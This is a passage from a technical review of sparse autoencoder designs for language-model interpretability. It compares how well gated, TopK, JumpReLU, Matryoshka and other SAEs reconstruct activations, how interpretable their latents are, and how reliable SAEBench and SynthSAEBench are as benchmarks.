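In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with two different losses and found similar curves for both, below JumpReLU's. The original loss left about 40% of the latents dead at layer 20 of the residual stream, and the newer one avoided this, so dead latents can't be the main reason that gated SAEs did worse than JumpReLU SAEs in this comparison.

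### What very frequent latents contribute

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs may reconstruct better than gated SAEs partly because they allow some latents to be active very often. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues consistently found more latents active on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in gated ones. In Anthropic's runs, TopK SAEs had many more latents active on over 1% of tokens than gated SAEs did, even when $k$ was 20 and the gated L0 was 37.

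These latents are few but account for a noticeable share of L0. In the JumpReLU study, they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, which is at most 78 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so 78 of them would contribute at least 7.8 to the average L0, in SAEs whose L0 is below 100. Anthropic also points out that such latents have an above-average effect on reconstruction.

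An SAE that can use a few latents on a large fraction of tokens has something like a small dense component alongside its sparse code, which lowers the error efficiently if the activations contain dense structure. Gated SAEs mostly lack these frequent latents. A penalty on the size of the gate's pre-activations would presumably discourage them, since it applies on every token where the latent is active. JumpReLU's penalty does not depend on how strong an activation is.

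In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may already be close to the best frontier available to SAEs without very frequently active latents. Changing JumpReLU's loss to discourage these latents might then move its curve back towards the gated one. If so, the gap between gated and JumpReLU SAEs would come from a choice about which latents to allow, and better training of gated SAEs wouldn't remove it. However, gated SAEs had as many latents active on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and sometimes considerably more, so JumpReLU SAEs have more only of the most frequent latents.

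### Who obtained each result

When the gap is small, results from the paper that introduced a design deserve some suspicion because tuning can affect the comparison, as the JumpReLU momentum setting illustrates. The amount of independent support for these results therefore matters.

Several comparisons have found that L1 SAEs reconstruct less accurately than newer designs. Google DeepMind reported this gap for gated SAEs, and OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed it. Mudide and colleagues and SAEBench also found L1 behind TopK.

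Researchers at OpenAI, who developed TopK SAEs, reported that they outperform gated SAEs on LM loss. The Switch benchmark, from a different group, supports this result, although Switch SAEs are made of small TopK SAEs, so that group had a reason to train TopK well. SAEBench also supports the result.

The remaining comparisons have less independent support than the number of papers suggests, because the papers share authors. Neel Nanda is an author of the gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers and of SAEBench, and Arthur Conmy worked on all of these except BatchTopK. JumpReLU's lead over gated was reported by the group that invented both designs, and SAEBench, which agrees, isn't fully independent of that group. The same goes for BatchTopK's lead over TopK. JumpReLU's small lead over TopK has the weakest support, because the BatchTopK paper supports it only on LM loss at some sparsity levels,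 and SAEBench found the reverse.

The overlap in authors doesn't seem to have biased SAEBench towards those authors' designs. Karvonen and colleagues ranked JumpReLU below TopK, which came from another laboratory. Karvonen and Rager had also helped to develop p-annealing, which finished second to last.

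## Whether better reconstruction at equal L0 means better latents

Researchers train SAEs to get latents that each respond to something recognisable in the text. They use reconstruction error as a proxy for that goal because nobody knows which features a language model uses. A design may reconstruct better at equal L0 because its latents match those features better, or for reasons that leave the latents no better or even make them worse.

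### One L0, different latents

L0 is the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so very different dictionaries can have the same L0. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents, each active on one token in 2,500, which gives an L0 of 40. A second SAE has 100,000 latents that are each active on one token in 5,000, plus 50 that are each active on 40% of tokens. Its L0 is also 40, but on an average token, 20 of the 40 active latents come from those 50.

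Real designs differ in this way too. In Anthropic's runs, TopK SAEs had more very frequent latents than gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these latents than gated SAEs, and that JumpReLU SAEs had as many as TopK SAEs or fewer.

These latents may explain part of JumpReLU's lead over gated, so it matters whether they are useful. Anthropic examined the most frequent latents in a TopK SAE with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents, and concluded that they did not look pathological. But at $k = 100$ it found dozens of latents that were active on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that frequent latents in JumpReLU SAEs were harder to interpret, but became easier to interpret as the SAEs became sparser. So two designs with equally useful latents at an L0 of 20 may not have equally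 useful latents at an L0 of 100.

Anthropic had already abandoned the tanh penalty because its latents were harder to interpret, even though it gave a better frontier. After the TopK results, Anthropic became less sure of this judgement, since the tanh SAEs also had many latents that fired frequently and might have been fine at a lower L0.

### Blinded human ratings

The most direct test is to ask people whether they can make sense of a latent. For the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters randomly chosen latents from gated and L1 SAEs without revealing which design each came from. The raters were authors or experienced colleagues, and they answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each latent was interpretable. They rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, giving 171 pairs matched on language model, layer, site and rater, but not on L0.

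With "No" scored as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, equivalent to moving 13 latents in 100 up one step. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$. The interval is labelled 90% in the text but 95% in a figure caption. The $p$-value fits 90% better, because a 95% interval with its lower end at zero would usually go with a one-sided $p$ of about 0.025.

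Anthropic scored 100 latents from its different runs on two five-point scales, one for how consistently a latent followed a pattern and one for how complex the pattern was, and found no discernible difference between runs. The scorers saw each latent's strongest examples and examples from seven further bands of activation strength. Anthropic left out the weakest bands because gated and TopK SAEs have recognisably different weak activations, which would have revealed the design to the scorers. This also excluded the stray activations that are supposed to be the L1 design's main weakness.

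The JumpReLU paper's study is the largest. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings, 135 each for gated, TopK and JumpReLU. The ratings had similar distributions for all three designs.

"No significant difference" means little unless we know how large a difference the study could have detected. The last column of the table estimates the true difference each study would have had an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level.

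| Study | Designs | Latents rated | Result | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated paper | L1, gated | 342 | Gated 0.13 higher on a scale of 0 to 2 | About 0.22 |
| Anthropic | L1, gated, TopK | 100 | No discernible difference | About 0.8 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU paper | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | 405 | Similar | 14 to 17 percentage points in the share rated "Yes" |

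(The first estimate takes the interval as a 90% one. The second assumes 25 latents from each of four runs and a standard deviation of one point. The third assumes that raters answered "Yes" for between 50% and 80% of latents.)

All three studies rule out a dramatic difference but are too small to reliably detect a moderate one. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two designs would take roughly 1,000 to 1,600 ratings per design. The JumpReLU study has 135 per design, split evenly across three very different sparsity levels. With 45 ratings at each level, it could miss a gap of 25 percentage points at any one L0.

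Random sampling also makes the ratings nearly uninformative about the high-frequency latents that may explain JumpReLU's lead over gated. At most 0.06% of the latents in the JumpReLU study's SAEs were active on more than 10% of tokens, so a sample of 135 would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 of them. The ratings therefore describe the average latent in the dictionary, although anyone inspecting the active latents on real tokens would see the frequent ones often.

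### Ratings by language models

Automated ratings allow much larger samples. In the JumpReLU paper, the language model Gemini Flash wrote a description of each latent from examples of its activity, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent was active on each token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was highest for TopK, slightly lower for JumpReLU, and slightly lower again for gated. The correlation varied far more between latents of the same design than between designs.

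This ordering doesn't quite match the reconstruction results, where JumpReLU was level with TopK or slightly ahead. But the averages combine SAEs with very different L0s, so a difference in sparsity could produce a gap this small. Gemini Flash also predicted activity on the same sequences it had used to write the descriptions, which is easier than predicting it on new text. Even latents from a randomly initialised SAE had a positive average correlation, though a much lower one.

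Anthropic scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs in a similar way. Its gated SAE and its TopK SAE with $k = 20$ scored as well as an L1 SAE that had a lower L0 and a far larger reconstruction error. On this evidence, the better reconstruction did not make the latents less interpretable. Anthropic adds that the newer designs have fewer weak activations, which may make their activity easier to predict even if the stronger activations are no clearer.

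### How a worse dictionary can save active latents

Some improvements on the frontier come directly from latents that are harder to use. Feature absorption is one example, and it can happen whenever one feature implies another. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with the word "short", which always starts with S. If $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction for "short", then the activation on the token "short" contains $s + w$. An SAE with a latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct this sum.

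If we change the second latent's direction to $s + w$ and silence the first latent on this token, the reconstruction stays the same with one active latent instead of two. This moves the SAE to a better place on the frontier plot, but the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that nobody would guess from its other activations.

Matryoshka SAEs should resist this. Their training loss requires each of several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest part has too few latents to represent every specific feature, so it tends to learn general ones. The latents for these general features have to stay active even when a more specific latent outside that part is also active.

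SAEBench compares seven SAE designs, trained on the same data, on eight measurements, including reconstruction and absorption. The table gives the results for every measurement except reconstruction, for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measurement | What it tests | Results by design |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whether latents for a word's first letter have gaps that other latents fill | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
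| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can classify a known concept | Matryoshka best or nearly so at moderate L0; L1 best above an L0 of 200 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using, say, gender to predict profession | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
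| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents damages only that class's classifier | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else | L1 comparable to the others |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description | No clear ranking |

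At moderate L0, the Matryoshka design ranks fifth of seven on reconstruction but leads on five other measurements. Karvonen and colleagues put its lead on absorption and SCR at 30% to 40%. Gated SAEs do better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but consistently worse on absorption. L1 does badly on both reconstruction and most of the other measurements, so the frontier plot is a fair guide at the bottom of the ranking.

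Karvonen and colleagues say that the other measurements often don't distinguish between gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. The designs differ in reconstruction below an L0 of 100, but those differences don't clearly correspond to differences in how useful the latents are. That could mean the reconstruction gains don't matter in practice, or that the measurements are too noisy to show their benefit.

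The results also depend on the language model and the training recipe. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents concepts like professions only weakly. In the December 2024 version of the benchmark, L1 SAEs trained with the older Anthropic recipe had less absorption than the other designs. In the later version, which used the April 2024 recipe, they had the most. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a high proportion of dead latents, which would make it a product of failed training rather than a benefit of the L1 penalty. This explanation fits their finding that absorption gets worse with width in most designs, because a dictionary full of dead latents is effectively narrow.

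### Checking latents against known features

None of these measurements can establish whether a latent matches a feature of the language model, because the true features are unknown. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem by generating the activations from features they chose. They use 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features occur much more often than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

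The benchmark includes L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, but no gated or ordinary TopK SAEs. All have 4,096 latents and were trained at L0s from 15 to 45, with a controller setting the sparsity of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, taking whichever best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed.

Two scores measure the latents. The first is the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions and true directions, matched one to one. The second is an F1 score that treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

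Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both scores, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed best, had poor latents, so the design at the top of the frontier plot was a bad choice in the one setting where the correct latents are known. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on everything, with almost identical F1 scores at L0s of 20 and 25, which agrees with their near tie on language models.

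Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and should be harder to separate. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for most designs, but for Matching Pursuit it rose while both latent scores fell. This is probably because Matching Pursuit's flexible encoder can use chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the features. The result fits Bricken and colleagues' warning about very strong search algorithms.

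In one variation, where a feature's strength varied a lot between tokens, L1 SAEs unexpectedly recovered the true directions better than any other design. This adds to the evidence from the recoding experiments on random directions that an L1 SAE can have a good dictionary despite poor reconstruction.

The data contain the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka training is meant for, which might explain the Matryoshka result, but the pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy. The best Matryoshka SAEs still reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. The data are also easier for SAEs than a real language model's activations, because every feature is a single direction by construction.

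### Why the true dictionary can lose

*Sparse but Wrong*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, raises a more fundamental objection to frontier plots. It argues that if L0 is lower than the number of features present, the correct dictionary doesn't minimise reconstruction error, so training moves away from it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two features, A and B, have perpendicular directions of length one. Both are present on 40% of tokens, each is present alone on 10%, and neither on the remaining 40%. The SAE may use only one latent per token. With the true directions, it reconstructs a lone feature perfectly but loses one of the two whenever both are present. We then add half of A's direction to B's latent and rescale the result to length one.

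| Features present | Share of tokens | Error, true directions | Error, B's latent mixed with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.2 |
| A only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 10% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The mixed dictionary has a quarter of the error with the same number of active latents, but its second latent no longer stands for B. Even a slight mixture helps. If B's latent contains $\varepsilon$ times A's direction, the error on tokens with both features becomes

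$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx 1 - 2\varepsilon,$$

while the error on tokens with only B rises from 0 to about $\varepsilon^2$. For small $\varepsilon$ the saving is always larger than the cost. Gradient descent that starts at the true dictionary will therefore leave it, and the paper proves this for a more general model.

In a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for four of the features picked up part of the fifth, which was correlated with them. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative part of it. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while the true dictionary had 4.88. The true dictionary did worse at every L0 below 11, so a frontier plot would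 have ranked it below the trained SAE.

An L0 above the true value also led to mixed latents, but many correct ones remained. When L0 was too low, every latent was affected.

This shows that a higher curve can come from worse latents, but not that this happened in any published comparison between two designs. Both curves in such a comparison come from trained SAEs, and both SAEs would mix features if L0 is too low. The SAE with less error may mix them more or may have a better encoder, and we can't tell which from the plot.

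Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. The scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 on both models. They also measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when many latents contain parts of the same features. It rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. If these are good signs of the right L0, most of the 2024 comparisons used L0s well below it, between 16 and 150. A peak in probing scores is only indirect evidence, though, and at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s above 200.

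### When the best L0 depends on the design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The two behaved alike at low L0, where both did badly on sparse probing, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. Decoder directions were least similar at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, the similarity rose much less for JumpReLU.

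They suspect that the thresholds are responsible. At an L0 of 750, their measurements suggested that BatchTopK's single threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others, whereas JumpReLU can adjust each latent separately. In the toy model with a true L0 of 11, a wide range of sparsity coefficients gave JumpReLU SAEs with L0s close to 11. (These JumpReLU SAEs follow a training procedure that Anthropic published in January 2025, so the result may not apply to the original 2024 recipe.)

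A comparison at a single L0 can therefore favour one design. BatchTopK and JumpReLU would look equal at an L0 of 50, but JumpReLU would do much better at 1,000. SAEBench has similar cases. Matryoshka SAEs lead at L0s of 40 to 200 but often lose their lead above 200, where L1 SAEs are the best design for single-latent probing.

The obvious fix is to train each design at many L0s and compare the whole curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this for every measurement, with L0s from 20 to 200, because many scores change with sparsity. It largely solves the problem for scores that peak at some L0, such as sparse probing, because each design can be judged at its own best L0, provided the range includes it. The recommended range would only just reach the peaks that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, and it might miss JumpReLU's. Picking the best point from a noisy curve also favors whichever design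 has more runs.

A sweep doesn't help in the same way with reconstruction, because the error keeps falling as L0 rises and the curve has no peak to mark the right L0. In the toy model, a sweep would show the true dictionary losing at every L0 below 11, and only someone who already knew the true L0 would know to ignore those results. Sweeping protects against an unlucky choice of L0, but it can't correct a measure that favors mixed latents over most of the range.

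A design also may not have a single best L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability was often better at low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0 above 400. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than the 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests because they give weight to tasks on which sparser SAEs do better.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

These rankings depend on the reliability of the measurements behind them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of SAEBench's measurements, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one particular failure, and unlearning.

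To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same JumpReLU SAE with different random seeds. He calculated that two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. He also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether the scores rose with the similarity between learned and true directions. The correlations in the table compare rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

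| Measurement | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
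| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | not given |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

(The correlations for sparse probing come from a synthetic version of the task, in which the classifier looks for features that the SAE is wide enough to learn.)

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 10 removed, TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03), and a perfect SAE, built from the true features, had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SAEBench's main SCR and TPP results remove 20 latents. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 with fewer than 20 removed and −0.31 with 50 removed.

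That removes two of the five measurements on which Matryoshka SAEs lead. Their lead on RAVEL is more reliable because the overall score is stable when repeated. Their lead in single-latent probing comes from the version with 5 datasets, where a difference below 0.035 could be noise and Karvonen and colleagues say scores fall in a narrow range. Absorption is still untested. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests largely on RAVEL, absorption and the synthetic data, which is respectable evidence but narrower than a lead on five of eight measurements. For the same reason, L1's last places on SCR and TPP are no longer strong evidence against it.

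Evaluating one SAE repeatedly also understates the noise in a comparison, because training runs of the same design differ. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three seeds each. Only 7 of the 34 scores he examined differed between the four versions by more than chance would explain. Four of the seven were reconstruction scores, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and the larger probing benchmark with one or five latents. On several of the rest, including the older single-latent probing score, each seed produced a different winner. Rankings by different scores had an average correlation of only 0.08 for these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed much more in design and L0.

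Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU probably lie between these two cases, so SAEBench's failure to separate them is weak evidence that their latents are equally good. Its SAEs came mostly from single training runs, and noise could easily have hidden a real but moderate difference. The human ratings have the same weakness.

Chanin is also an author of SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and *Sparse but Wrong*, and the audit uses SynthSAEBench to define true quality. His criticism of SCR and TPP is more credible because it goes against a benchmark he helped to build. But the evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better latents depends heavily on synthetic data from one small group, and a different model of how features behave might give a different ranking.
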